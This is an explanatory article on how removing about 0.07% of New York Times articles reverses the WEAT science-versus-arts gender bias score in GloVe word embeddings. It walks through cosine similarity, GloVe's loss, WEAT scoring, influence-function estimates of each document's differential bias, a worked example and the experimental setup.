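# How removing a few documents can reverse a bias score measured on word embeddings

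## Word embeddings and how their bias is scored

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a vector, which is a list of numbers that an algorithm computes from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text. Researchers score embeddings for bias by comparing how close certain words' vectors are to one another. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) removed 0.07% of the articles from a New York Times corpus and retrained the embedding, which reversed the sign of a standard gender bias score. Science words had leaned male relative to arts words, and after the retraining they leaned female.

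### Vectors and cosines

The vectors in the New York Times experiment had 200 numbers each. A person can't interpret the individual numbers. The information is in how the vectors relate to each other, since words that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors that point in similar directions. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) repeats what became the standard illustration, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose closest word is "queen".

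The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it leaves a value that depends only on their directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

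In practice, unrelated words often have a cosine above zero. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured an average cosine of 0.19 between randomly sampled vectors in one widely used embedding. A cosine of 0.2 between "astronomy" and "he" therefore means little on its own. It becomes informative when compared with the cosine between "astronomy" and "she", and bias scores are based on such differences.

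### From documents to a table of counts

GloVe, the algorithm that Brunet and colleagues studied, fits its word vectors to a co-occurrence matrix rather than to the text itself. This matrix, X, is a table computed from the corpus (the collection of documents), with one row and one column for each word in the vocabulary. The entry X<sub>ij</sub> is a weighted count of how often word j appears near word i, and closer pairs usually count for more. In the New York Times setup, "near" meant within eight words on either side.

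This step discards a lot of information. For example, "this woman is an astronomer" and "no woman is an astronomer" add the same amount to the cell for "woman" and "astronomer".

Since the table holds nothing but counts, it is a sum. Each document k has its own small table X<sup>(k)</sup>, and the table for the corpus is all of these added together:

$$X = \sum_{k=1}^{n} X^{(k)}$$

Removing document k from the corpus means subtracting its table of counts from the full matrix, which gives X − X<sup>(k)</sup> without recounting the other documents. The New York Times vocabulary has 213,687 words, so the full matrix has about 46 billion cells. Nearly all of them are empty, and a single article affects only the cells for pairs of words it contains. An article's contribution to the word vectors can't simply be subtracted in the same way, because it depends on how the vectors are then fitted to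 the counts.

### What GloVe minimises

GloVe looks for vectors that reproduce the logarithms of the counts. It starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps to make this quantity, the loss, as small as it can:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i^{\top}u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

- V is the number of words in the vocabulary, and i and j each run over all of them.
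- w<sub>i</sub> is the vector of word i, with D numbers in it. These are the vectors that make up the finished embedding.
- u<sub>j</sub> is a second vector, also with D numbers, for word j in its role as a neighbour. The product w<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup>u<sub>j</sub> is the same entry-by-entry multiplication as in the cosine, without the division by length.
- b<sub>i</sub> and c<sub>j</sub> are single numbers, one pair per word, that can take up the general frequency of a word. Statisticians call them bias terms, which has nothing to do with prejudice.
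- X<sub>ij</sub> is the co-occurrence count.
- f is a weighting function, which decides how much each pair matters.

The bracket is a prediction error, the fitted value minus the true log count, and the loss adds up the squares of these errors. The weighting function is

$$f(x) = \min\left(\left(\frac{x}{x_{max}}\right)^{\alpha},\ 1\right)$$

with x<sub>max</sub> = 100 and α = 0.75 in the original GloVe work and in the 2019 experiment. A pair with a count of 100 or more gets full weight. At a count of 10 the weight is about 0.18, and at a count of 1 it is about 0.03. Pairs that never occur together get no weight at all, which also avoids the logarithm of zero.

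For the New York Times corpus, this means fitting roughly 86 million numbers. Two runs on the same articles with different random starting values produce slightly different embeddings, so the bias score also varies slightly between runs.

The other well-known algorithm of the period, word2vec, from Mikolov and colleagues, works through the text directly instead of building a table of counts. It adjusts the vectors to predict a word from its neighbours (the continuous bag-of-words version) or the neighbours from the word (skip-gram).

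### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the score that the New York Times removal reversed. WEAT is modelled on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. Responding faster to one pairing of categories than to another counts as evidence of a mental association. WEAT uses the cosines between word vectors instead of reaction times.

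The test needs four lists of words. Two lists of target words, equal in length, stand for the concepts under study. Two lists of attribute words stand for whatever the concepts might lean towards. Brunet and colleagues gave the name WEAT1 to a test with these lists:

| List | Role | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Science | target | science, technology, physics, chemistry, einstein, nasa, experiment, astronomy |
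| Arts | target | poetry, art, shakespeare, dance, literature, novel, symphony, drama |
| Male | attribute | male, man, boy, brother, he, him, his, son |
| Female | attribute | female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers, daughter |

The label can mislead, because the science and arts test is usually numbered eighth among the ten original tests. Caliskan and colleagues used the same targets but slightly different gender words. Their list had "father", "uncle" and "grandfather" where the 2019 list has "male", "man" and "boy", and the female words differ in the same way.

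Scoring takes two steps. Each target word c first gets an association, its average cosine with the male words minus its average cosine with the female words:

$$g(c) = \underset{a \in male}{\text{mean}}\ \cos(c,a) \;-\; \underset{b \in female}{\text{mean}}\ \cos(c,b)$$

A positive association means that the word lies closer to the male list. The WEAT effect size is then the average association of the science words minus the average association of the arts words, divided by the standard deviation of the associations across all sixteen target words:

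$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{science}\ g \;-\; \text{mean}_{arts}\ g}{\text{std-dev}_{science\,\cup\,arts}\ g}$$

Brunet and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by one less than the number of words.

### A small example

Suppose each list had only two words, with the following invented cosines.

| | he | man | she | woman | male mean | female mean | association |
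|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| astronomy | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| poetry | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| dance | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.24 | −0.08 |

The science words average 0.06 and the arts words −0.02, a difference of 0.08. All four words together average 0.02, and they differ from that average by 0.08, 0, 0.02 and −0.10. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0168. Dividing by three and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.075, so the effect size is 0.08 / 0.075, or about 1.07.

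In the table, "poetry" leans slightly male, more so than "astronomy", but the score is still well above zero because its numerator uses only the average of each group. The score would also still be 1.07 if every association were a tenth of its size, since the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor. WEAT measures how cleanly the two groups separate, so the score can be high even when the cosine differences are tiny.

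### The ceiling, zero and the sign

Dividing by the spread across all the target words also puts a limit on the score. Call the difference between the two group averages m. For a given m, the spread is smallest when all eight science words share one association and all eight arts words share another. Every word then lies m/2 from the overall average. The sixteen squared distances add up to 16 × m²/4 = 4m², the sample variance is 4m²/15, and the standard deviation is 2m/√15. The score is therefore

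$$d_{max} = \frac{m}{2m/\sqrt{15}} = \frac{\sqrt{15}}{2} \approx 1.94$$

Any variation within a group increases the standard deviation and lowers the score below this maximum. The other common form of the standard deviation, which divides by sixteen instead of fifteen, would make the maximum exactly 2. In the small example, with two words on each side, the maximum is √3, about 1.73.

Ono and colleagues note that researchers interpret the score using the conventions for Cohen's d, a common measure of the difference between two groups, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. I would treat that as a loose analogy, if only because Cohen's d, unlike the score, divides by the spread within the groups and has no ceiling.

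Brunet and colleagues report an average WEAT score of 1.14 for the unmodified New York Times corpus. With eight words in each target set, that score corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 1.36, and a WEAT score of 1.9 corresponds to a Cohen's d of 9.5.

A score of zero means the science words and the arts words have the same average association. Individual words can still be associated with gender, since all sixteen could lean male to the same degree, or strong leanings in both directions could cancel out within each group. A negative score means the arts words lie closer to the male words, on average, than the science words do.

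A change in one word's association can be enough to reverse the score. In the small example, if the association of "astronomy" fell from 0.02 to −0.14, the science average would drop to −0.02, equal to the arts average, and the score would be zero. If it fell to −0.20, the score would be −0.23, even though "physics" would lean as far towards "he" and "man" as before.

Caliskan and colleagues pair the effect size with a significance test. There are 12,870 ways to split sixteen words into two groups of eight, and the p-value is the share of those splits that separate the associations more strongly than the real division into science and arts. Because the test reshuffles the words but keeps the embedding fixed, a small p-value is not evidence that the score would persist if the documents changed.

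### What the score was taken to show

The case for WEAT rested on its agreement with results from psychology. In a laboratory study with 83 participants, the Implicit Association Test had linked science with men and arts with women at an effect size of 1.47. Caliskan and colleagues got 1.24 from an embedding of 840 billion words and word fragments of web text. For mathematics and arts, the effect sizes were 0.82 among 28,108 people online and 1.06 in the embedding. The direction matched in both cases, but, as Caliskan and colleagues warn, the sizes are not comparable because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people.

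They also used a related test, which scores one word at a time, to compare embeddings with labour statistics. The gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015.

Caliskan and colleagues concluded from these results that ordinary language contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases", and that a machine that learns from language will pick them up. To illustrate the harm, they described a crude program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. European-American names lay closer to pleasant words than African-American names did, so the program would rate the same review differently depending on the actors' names.

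They expected other corpora and algorithms to give similar results, and had some evidence for this because the tests were significant again with word2vec vectors trained on Google News. This agreement between two very large collections supports treating the score as a fact about English in general, but it does not show how much the score for one collection depends on a few of its documents. The New York Times experiment examined that question. The choice of formula also matters. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) found that three popular scoring rules generally did not agree.

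### Static embeddings today

GloVe and word2vec date from the 2010s. Researchers call their vectors static because each word has the same vector in every sentence. The arts list includes "novel" in the sense of a book, but the word's vector also reflects phrases in the corpus such as "novel approach" and "novel virus". Later language models compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, and they have replaced static embeddings for most uses.

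Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new GloVe vectors on 2024 data, partly because the 2014 set had no entry for "covid". They think static vectors are still useful when data or computing power is limited, or when researchers want a model they can interpret.

WEAT has also been applied to newer models and other kinds of text. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies it to job postings with two recent embedding models, and *BhashaKritika* (2025) applies it to synthetic Hindi text meant for training language models, with word lists for caste and religion as well as gender. WEAT does not always transfer well. Ono and colleagues found that random vectors in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had an average cosine of 0.997, which leaves little room for differences. When they rescaled the space to spread the vectors out,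 the science and arts score went from −0.54 to 0.81 with no change to the training text.

Static vectors still have an advantage for measuring attitudes in text because they stay fixed, so every text is scored by the same measure. Deng and Li (2026), in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, used GloVe to score posts by 177,829 users of a Chinese fitness app for things like commitment to a goal. They preferred it to large language models because those models' output can change with the prompt or an update.

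Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, trained a separate skip-gram embedding on Japanese books and magazines for each year of the twentieth century, and tracked a WEAT-style association from 1900 to 1998. Words for work and politics moved away from the female words before 1945 and back towards them afterwards, while words for the home showed no significant trend. For 18 occupations, the association correlated only moderately (0.36) with women's actual share of the jobs. The paper computes confidence intervals for the yearly home, work and politics scores by resampling the words on the lists a thousand times. These intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of words, but don't show how much a year's score depends on particular books and magazines.

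## Estimating what one document contributes to the score

A researcher could measure how much one article contributes to the WEAT score by deleting it, training a new embedding on the remaining articles and scoring that embedding. The New York Times corpus has 1,412,846 articles, and each would need its own training run. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues, 2024), one GloVe run with a vocabulary of similar size took about 40 minutes on 48 processor cores. At that pace, running all of them would take about 107 years.

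Retraining the embedding once without each article wouldn't reveal a typical article's effect on the score, because random variation between training runs hides it. Brunet and colleagues therefore estimate the effect with a formula that starts from an embedding they have already trained.

### Differential bias

The quantity they estimate is the differential bias of a part p of the corpus:

$$\Delta_p B = B(w) - B(\tilde{w})$$

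The score B can be any measure that reduces an embedding to a single number, such as the WEAT effect size. The embedding w is trained on the full corpus, and w̃ is trained on the corpus without the part p. This part is usually one document, but it can also be a paragraph or a set of documents removed together, as long as it makes up only a small share of the corpus.

Removing an article with a positive differential bias lowers the score, and removing one with a negative differential bias raises it. For example, if the score is 1.14 with an article and 1.13 without it, the article's differential bias is +0.01.

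Each value compares the full corpus with a corpus that lacks only that article, so the values for all 1.4 million articles need not add up to the total bias of 1.14. They are therefore not a decomposition in the strict sense, although Brunet and colleagues describe them as decomposing the total bias so that an analyst could, for example, compare articles from different years.

### The influence function

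An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if some of its training data changed. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small problems, such as a 1980 study with 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

Suppose a model has parameters θ and training data z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>n</sub>, and L(z<sub>i</sub>, θ) is the loss on one data point. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss:

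$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

The derivation uses the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The gradient, ∇R, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. At the minimum every slope is zero, since otherwise a small step downhill would reduce the loss. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter, and its entries are the rates at which each slope changes as each parameter changes. For a model with a single parameter, the Hessian is the curvature of the loss.

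Now replace one data point, z<sub>k</sub>, with an altered version, z̃<sub>k</sub>. The replacement can happen gradually, by adding a weight ε to the new version and taking the same weight away from the old one:

$$\tilde{\theta}(\varepsilon) = \underset{\theta}{\text{argmin}}\ \left\{R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(\tilde{z}_k, \theta) - \varepsilon L(z_k, \theta)\right\}$$

At ε = 0 nothing has changed. At ε = 1/n the replacement is complete, because each data point has a weight of 1/n in the average. The new parameters θ̃ minimise the new loss, so the gradient of that loss must be zero at θ̃:

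$$0 = \nabla R(\tilde{\theta}) + \varepsilon\left[\nabla L(\tilde{z}_k, \tilde{\theta}) - \nabla L(z_k, \tilde{\theta})\right]$$

This equation is hard to solve directly because θ̃ appears inside every gradient. If θ̃ is close to θ*, though, each gradient at θ̃ is roughly the gradient at θ* plus the second derivatives times the step from one to the other. Writing that step as Δ = θ̃ − θ* gives

$$0 \approx \nabla R(\theta^*) + \varepsilon\left[\nabla L(\tilde{z}_k, \theta^*) - \nabla L(z_k, \theta^*)\right] + \left(H + \varepsilon\left[\nabla^2 L(\tilde{z}_k, \theta^*) - \nabla^2 L(z_k, \theta^*)\right]\right)\Delta$$

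The first term is zero, since θ* minimised the original loss. The last term contains ε times Δ, a product of two small quantities, and the derivation drops it. Solving for Δ and setting ε to 1/n leaves the influence function:

$$\tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\left[\nabla L(\tilde{z}_k, \theta^*) - \nabla L(z_k, \theta^*)\right]$$

The bracket is the slope that the altered data point creates at the old parameters. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian amounts to dividing that slope by the curvature, which gives the distance the parameters have to move to bring the slope back to zero. The flatter the loss, the further they have to move.

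If several data points change at once, their gradients simply add up. For a set δ of altered points,

$$\tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\sum_{k \in \delta}\left[\nabla L(\tilde{z}_k, \theta^*) - \nabla L(z_k, \theta^*)\right]$$

as long as δ is small compared with n.

The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Koh and Liang checked the estimates by deleting data points and retraining. Predicted and actual changes matched closely for logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, which meets the assumptions. A small neural network violated both assumptions, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86.

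### Why the full Hessian is unusable

GloVe has 2V(D+1) parameters, counting its word vectors, context vectors and bias terms. For the New York Times corpus, that is 2 × 213,687 × 201, or 85,902,174. The Hessian has one row and one column per parameter, so it would contain about 7.4 quadrillion numbers. Storing it would take roughly 30 petabytes at four bytes per number, even before inverting it.

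For large models, Koh and Liang avoid this problem by approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a given vector without forming the full Hessian. The time this takes grows with the number of data points multiplied by the number of parameters. Brunet and colleagues concluded from their analysis and early experiments that this would still be too slow for their corpora.

Besides being very large, the full Hessian of GloVe has no inverse. Adding 1 to every b<sub>i</sub> and subtracting 1 from every c<sub>j</sub> leaves all the fitted values, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The loss has zero curvature in that direction, and inverting the Hessian would require dividing by that zero. Doubling the first number in every word vector and halving the first number in every context vector also leaves the loss unchanged, but it changes the cosines between word vectors, which are used to compute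 the WEAT score. The score therefore depends on where training started and how it proceeded, as well as on the loss.

### One block per word

Brunet and colleagues deal with both obstacles through one simplification. When they derive the estimate, they treat the context vectors u and the bias terms b and c as constants, so that only the word vectors can move. (Training itself still adjusts everything.)

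The "data points" in this version are the rows of the co-occurrence matrix, not the documents. Row i, written X<sub>i</sub>, holds all the counts for word i, and n equals V. Removing one article alters a row for every vocabulary word in it, which is why the derivation has to cover several data points. The loss on a single row is

$$L(X_i, w) = V\sum_{j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i^{\top}u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

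The factor V in front cancels the 1/V in the average, so the average over all rows is the ordinary GloVe loss.

The only word vector in this formula is w<sub>i</sub>. With the context vectors constant, moving the vector for "poetry" has no effect on how well the vector for "astronomy" fits its own row. Every second derivative that involves two different words is therefore zero. The Hessian breaks up into V separate blocks along its diagonal, each with D rows and D columns, and zeros everywhere else. The block for word i is

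$$H_{w_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{V} 2f(X_{ij})\,u_j u_j^{\top}$$

where u<sub>j</sub>u<sub>j</sub><sup>⊤</sup> is the table of products of every entry of u<sub>j</sub> with every other. In the New York Times setup a block is 200 by 200, or 40,000 numbers. The science and arts test uses 32 words, so it needs only 32 blocks.

Researchers also use block-diagonal Hessians for much larger models. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) lists them among the standard approximations for influence functions in deep learning. In a deep network, the approximation usually means ignoring interactions between groups of parameters that are all free to change. In GloVe, the approximation is to treat the context vectors and bias terms as constants, which makes the Hessian exactly block-diagonal.

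Vallebueno and colleagues use the same assumption to estimate how precisely the counts determine a word's position. They point out that each word vector then solves a weighted regression, in which the context vectors are the predictors and the log counts (minus the bias terms) are the outcomes. If a word has fewer distinct neighbours than its vector has numbers, the regression has too few observations and the word's block can't be inverted. On the New York Times corpus, their calculation worked for 96% of words with 50-number vectors, but for only 36% with 300-number vectors. Words like "astronomy" should have plenty of neighbours in a corpus of 976 million words, but a bias test that used rare surnames could run into this limit.

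The simplification leaves out indirect effects. Suppose an article mentions telescopes many times but never astronomy. Deleting it and retraining would shift the context vector of "telescope", which would then shift the word vector of "astronomy". The estimate leaves the word vector of "astronomy" unchanged. Vallebueno and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable, and the main support for it is that the estimates correlated very strongly with the results of retraining.

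### Scoring every document

Putting the block and the row loss into the influence function gives the update formula for one word vector:

$$\tilde{w}_i - w_i^* \approx -\frac{1}{V}H_{w_i}^{-1}\left[G_i(\tilde{X}) - G_i(X)\right]$$

X̃ is the co-occurrence matrix after subtracting the document's own counts, X − X<sup>(k)</sup>, and G<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of the loss on row i, taken with respect to the vector of word i:

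$$G_i(X) = 2V\sum_{j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i^{\top}u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij}\right)u_j$$

The V in the gradient cancels the 1/V in the update formula, so vocabulary size does not directly affect how far a vector moves.

If training had reached the exact minimum, the second gradient in the bracket would be zero. But training stops after a set number of passes (150 for the New York Times corpus), so a small gradient can remain. Subtracting it makes the estimate reflect only the change in the counts, and a word whose row doesn't change keeps exactly the same vector. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) note in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that when a neural network's training stops early, much of the change after retraining can come from the extra training rather than from the missing data, and that an influence estimate is arguably more useful in that respect.

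The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Train GloVe on the full corpus and keep all the parameters: w, u, b and c.
2. For each WEAT word, compute its block, the inverse of the block and the gradient with the original counts. These are the same for every document.
3. Take one document, count its co-occurrences and subtract them from the full matrix.
4. For each WEAT word in the document, compute the gradient with the new counts and apply the update formula.
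5. Compute the WEAT score with the new vectors in place of the old ones, and subtract it from the original score. The result is the document's estimated differential bias.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next document.

Most of the vocabulary never enters the calculation, so an article with none of the 32 WEAT words gets a differential bias of exactly zero. An article with no science or arts words can still get a nonzero value if it contains "she", because the vector for "she" is used to compute the associations of all sixteen target words.

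Brunet and colleagues trained ten embeddings with different random seeds, scored every document with each of them, and averaged the ten estimates. The ranking therefore took ten training runs instead of 1.4 million. For a removal set, they subtracted the counts of all its documents together and applied the update formula once. Adding up the documents' individual values gives a different answer, because the loss applies a logarithm and a weighting function to the counts, but they found the two answers to be close in practice.

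The values can also be used to change how much each document counts. In *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, McGovern (2021) kept all the documents in a Simple English Wikipedia corpus but adjusted each one's counts in proportion to its differential bias, so that documents that raise the score count slightly less and those that lower it count slightly more. The science and arts score fell from 0.577 to 0.461, averaged over ten trials, and performance on a standard word-analogy test stayed at about 35%. The starting score is puzzling because Brunet and colleagues report an average of 0.957 for a Simple English Wikipedia corpus with the same number of documents and words.

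### A worked example

Suppose each vector is a single number and the word "astronomy" has only three neighbours in the corpus. The context vectors, bias terms and counts below are invented, and the weights come from GloVe's usual weighting function. The product of the word and context vectors should match the target, which is the log count minus the bias terms.

| Neighbour | context vector u | b + c | count | log count | target t | weight f |
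|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 1 | 3 | 40 | 3.689 | 0.689 | 0.503 |
| she | −1 | 3 | 10 | 2.303 | −0.697 | 0.178 |
| telescope | 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 4.605 | 0.605 | 1 |

The vector w for "astronomy" minimises the sum of f(wu − t)² over the three rows. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\sum f u t}{\sum f u^2} = \frac{0.773}{0.931} = 0.831$$

Removing an article that contributes 4 to the count for "astronomy" and "she" lowers that count from 10 to 6. The log count falls to 1.792, the target to −1.208 and the weight to 0.121. The other two rows stay the same.

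The update formula needs the change in slope at the old vector. Each row contributes fu(wu − t) to the slope, leaving out a factor of 2 that also appears in the Hessian and cancels. Using unrounded values, the "she" row contributed 0.0237 before the removal and contributes −0.0458 after it, a change of −0.0695. The old Hessian, without its factor of 2, is the denominator above. The estimate is therefore

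$$\tilde{w} \approx 0.831 + \frac{0.0695}{0.931} = 0.905$$

An exact refit repeats the first calculation with the new numbers:

$$\tilde{w} = \frac{0.7955}{0.8742} = 0.910$$

The vector moves towards "he" and away from "she", as one would expect after the loss of an article in which "she" appears near "astronomy". The estimate covers 94% of the true movement. (The example can't go on to a WEAT score, because in one dimension every cosine is either 1 or −1.)

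The estimate is 6% too small because the derivation dropped the change in the Hessian. The estimate divides by the old value, 0.931, while the exact refit divides by the new one, 0.874. This is the only source of error, because with the context vectors and bias terms constant, the loss is quadratic in w, so its slope is linear and expanding it around the old vector is exact. Removing text never raises the weights, so in one dimension the estimate falls short of the exact refit unless the weights stay the same.

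Statisticians call the version with the updated Hessian a Newton step. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that it is exact for a quadratic loss, but that people rarely use it at scale because each removal requires a new inverse, while an influence function can reuse the old one. For GloVe, a Newton step would mean solving a new 200 by 200 system for each WEAT word in each article, which is much more work than reusing 32 inverses but still far less than retraining.

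In GloVe, the Hessian block for "astronomy" comes entirely from the row for "astronomy". Ignoring the change in the Hessian when an article is removed is therefore a good approximation if the article accounts for a small share of that row, regardless of the size of the rest of the corpus. The usual justification, that one data point among many barely affects the Hessian, doesn't apply here. The approximation gets worse for a rare word or a large removal set, and influence estimates for groups of data points can fail badly in other settings too.

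Retraining also differs from the exact refit in the example because it changes the context vectors and starts again from random values. In experiments with neural networks, Bae and colleagues found that most of the gap between influence estimates and retraining came from this fresh start, unfinished training, and a damping term that researchers add to make the Hessian invertible. The solver and the straight-line approximation caused little of the gap. The GloVe blocks normally need no damping term, but the fresh start matters because the full GloVe loss has many equally good minima.

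### The bias gradient

The same machinery can show which word pairs matter most to the score, without reference to any particular document. Brunet and colleagues call this the bias gradient. Its entry for row i and column j of the co-occurrence matrix is

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial X_{ij}} \approx \frac{\partial B}{\partial w_i}\cdot\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial X_{ij}}$$

This is the rate at which the score changes as that count increases. The first factor on the right is the effect of word i's vector on the score, which software can compute by automatic differentiation. The second is the effect of the count on that vector, which comes from differentiating the update formula. For the science and arts test, only the 32 rows of the WEAT words can have nonzero entries, which is at most 6.8 million of the 46 billion cells.

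The bias gradient also gives a quicker estimate of a document's differential bias. Multiply each of the document's counts by the matching entry of the gradient, and add up the results:

$$\Delta_k B \approx \sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial B}{\partial X_{ij}}\,X^{(k)}_{ij}$$

These estimates add up exactly across documents because each is a weighted sum of counts, but they assume that the score changes linearly with each count. In the worked example, the vector for "astronomy" changes at a rate of −0.021 per unit added to the "she" count, measured at the original count of 10. The table compares the change this slope implies with the other two calculations.

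| "she" count after removal | slope at 10 | update formula | exact refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 0.084 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.099 | 0.118 |
| 0 | 0.210 | 0.025 | 0.031 |

The three results agree when the change is small. When the pair disappears altogether, the straight-line estimate is off by a factor of almost seven, but the update formula stays fairly close because it uses the actual new count. The last two rows also show that the GloVe vector moves further when the count falls to 1 than when it falls to 0. The logarithm of 1 is 0, far below what the old vector implies for "she", so the vector has to move a long way to fit it. When the count is 0, the pair has no weight and drops out of the loss, so the vector moves most of the way back.

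The bias gradient can't handle added text that puts two words together for the first time, because the slope of the fit with respect to a pair's count grows without limit as the count approaches zero, and is undefined at zero. This problem doesn't arise with removals, since a count of zero can't fall any further. Added text is also fine if it only repeats pairs that already occur in the corpus. The update formula would still produce a number for a new pair, but Brunet and colleagues tested it only on removals.

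### What an analyst needs

Scoring documents this way requires the corpus, or at least each document's own co-occurrence counts. It also requires all the trained parameters, which a file of finished word vectors may not include. Vallebueno and colleagues note that the original GloVe program added each word's two vectors to produce a single embedding, and the two vectors can't be recovered from their sum.

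The bias gradient requires a differentiable bias score, and WEAT is differentiable except in degenerate cases, such as a spread of zero. The document-scoring algorithm does not need a differentiable score, because it only computes the score before and after the update. In principle it would work with a score that jumps, such as a count of how many science words lean male. Its speed depends on the score using few words, because a score based on the whole vocabulary would need a block for every word.

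The update formula is specific to GloVe. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2020), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, developed a counterpart for skip-gram, which has no matrix of counts to subtract from. They estimate each training example's influence on the WEAT score by multiplying the gradient of the loss on that example by an inverse Hessian and then by the gradient of the score. Unlike the GloVe method, this requires the score to be differentiable. They applied the method to 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, each containing a biased sentence and an edited, neutral version.

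## Removing a thousand New York Times articles

An estimated differential bias is only useful if retraining confirms it. Since the variation between training runs hides the effect of removing a single article, Brunet and colleagues removed articles in groups, retrained, and compared the new scores with the predictions. Fixing the random seed to eliminate the variation wasn't practical because many embedding programs give identical results only on a single processor thread, which would have made the experiments far too slow.

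### Two corpora and two tests

The larger corpus contains New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. The smaller one comes from a November 2017 copy of Simple English Wikipedia, an edition written in basic vocabulary.

| | New York Times | Simple English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,412,846 | 29,344 |
| Words of text | 975,624,317 | 17,033,637 |
| Vocabulary | 213,687 | 44,806 |
| Numbers per vector | 200 | 75 |
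| Training passes | 150 | 300 |
| Analogy accuracy | 54% | 35% |
| Science and arts score | 1.14 (± 0.124) | 0.957 (± 0.150) |
| Instruments and weapons score | 1.32 (± 0.056) | 0.108 (± 0.213) |

Analogy accuracy is a general check of an embedding's quality. It measures how often the embedding's top answer is correct on questions like "man is to king as woman is to what?"

The last row refers to a second WEAT, which compares 25 musical instruments with 25 weapons and uses pleasant and unpleasant words as the attributes. Brunet and colleagues wanted one bias that most people would find objectionable and one they would find harmless.

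Each score in the table is an average over ten embeddings trained on the same corpus, with the standard deviation in brackets. The instruments and weapons score on Wikipedia was not statistically significant, and its standard deviation is twice its average. The researchers kept it because the method doesn't require a strong initial bias.

### Which articles went into the removal sets

For each corpus and each test, the researchers ranked all the articles by estimated differential bias and chose sets to remove from both ends of the ranking. The sets contained 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 articles for Wikipedia, and 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 for the New York Times. Two corpora, two tests, two ends and five sizes made 40 targeted sets. Each set included all the smaller sets from the same end of the same ranking.

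They also drew 36 random sets as controls. Thirty came from Wikipedia, six for each of the five sizes. The other six came from the New York Times and had 10,000 articles each, because training on that corpus took much longer.

Brunet and colleagues then trained five new embeddings without each set, for a total of 380 retrainings in addition to the 20 original embeddings. Scoring the articles took little computation by comparison. They report that estimating the differential bias of every Wikipedia article took about two hours on a 16-core desktop computer, enough time to retrain fewer than a dozen embeddings.

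The names of the sets are easy to misread. "Decrease-1000" holds the 1,000 articles whose removal should decrease the score most, so they raise the score while they are in the corpus. The paper lists individual articles of this kind under the heading "bias increasing", and it uses a third pair of labels in its comparison with simple counting.

| Articles removed | Differential bias | Name of the set | Heading in the article list | Label in the counting comparison |
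|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-raising | positive | decrease | bias increasing | correct |
| Score-lowering | negative | increase | bias decreasing | aggravate |

### The reversal

Removing the 1,000 articles that most raised the science and arts score, 0.07% of the articles in the New York Times corpus, turned the average score negative. Brunet and colleagues tried removing sets of only five sizes, so a set smaller than 1,000 might also reverse the score.

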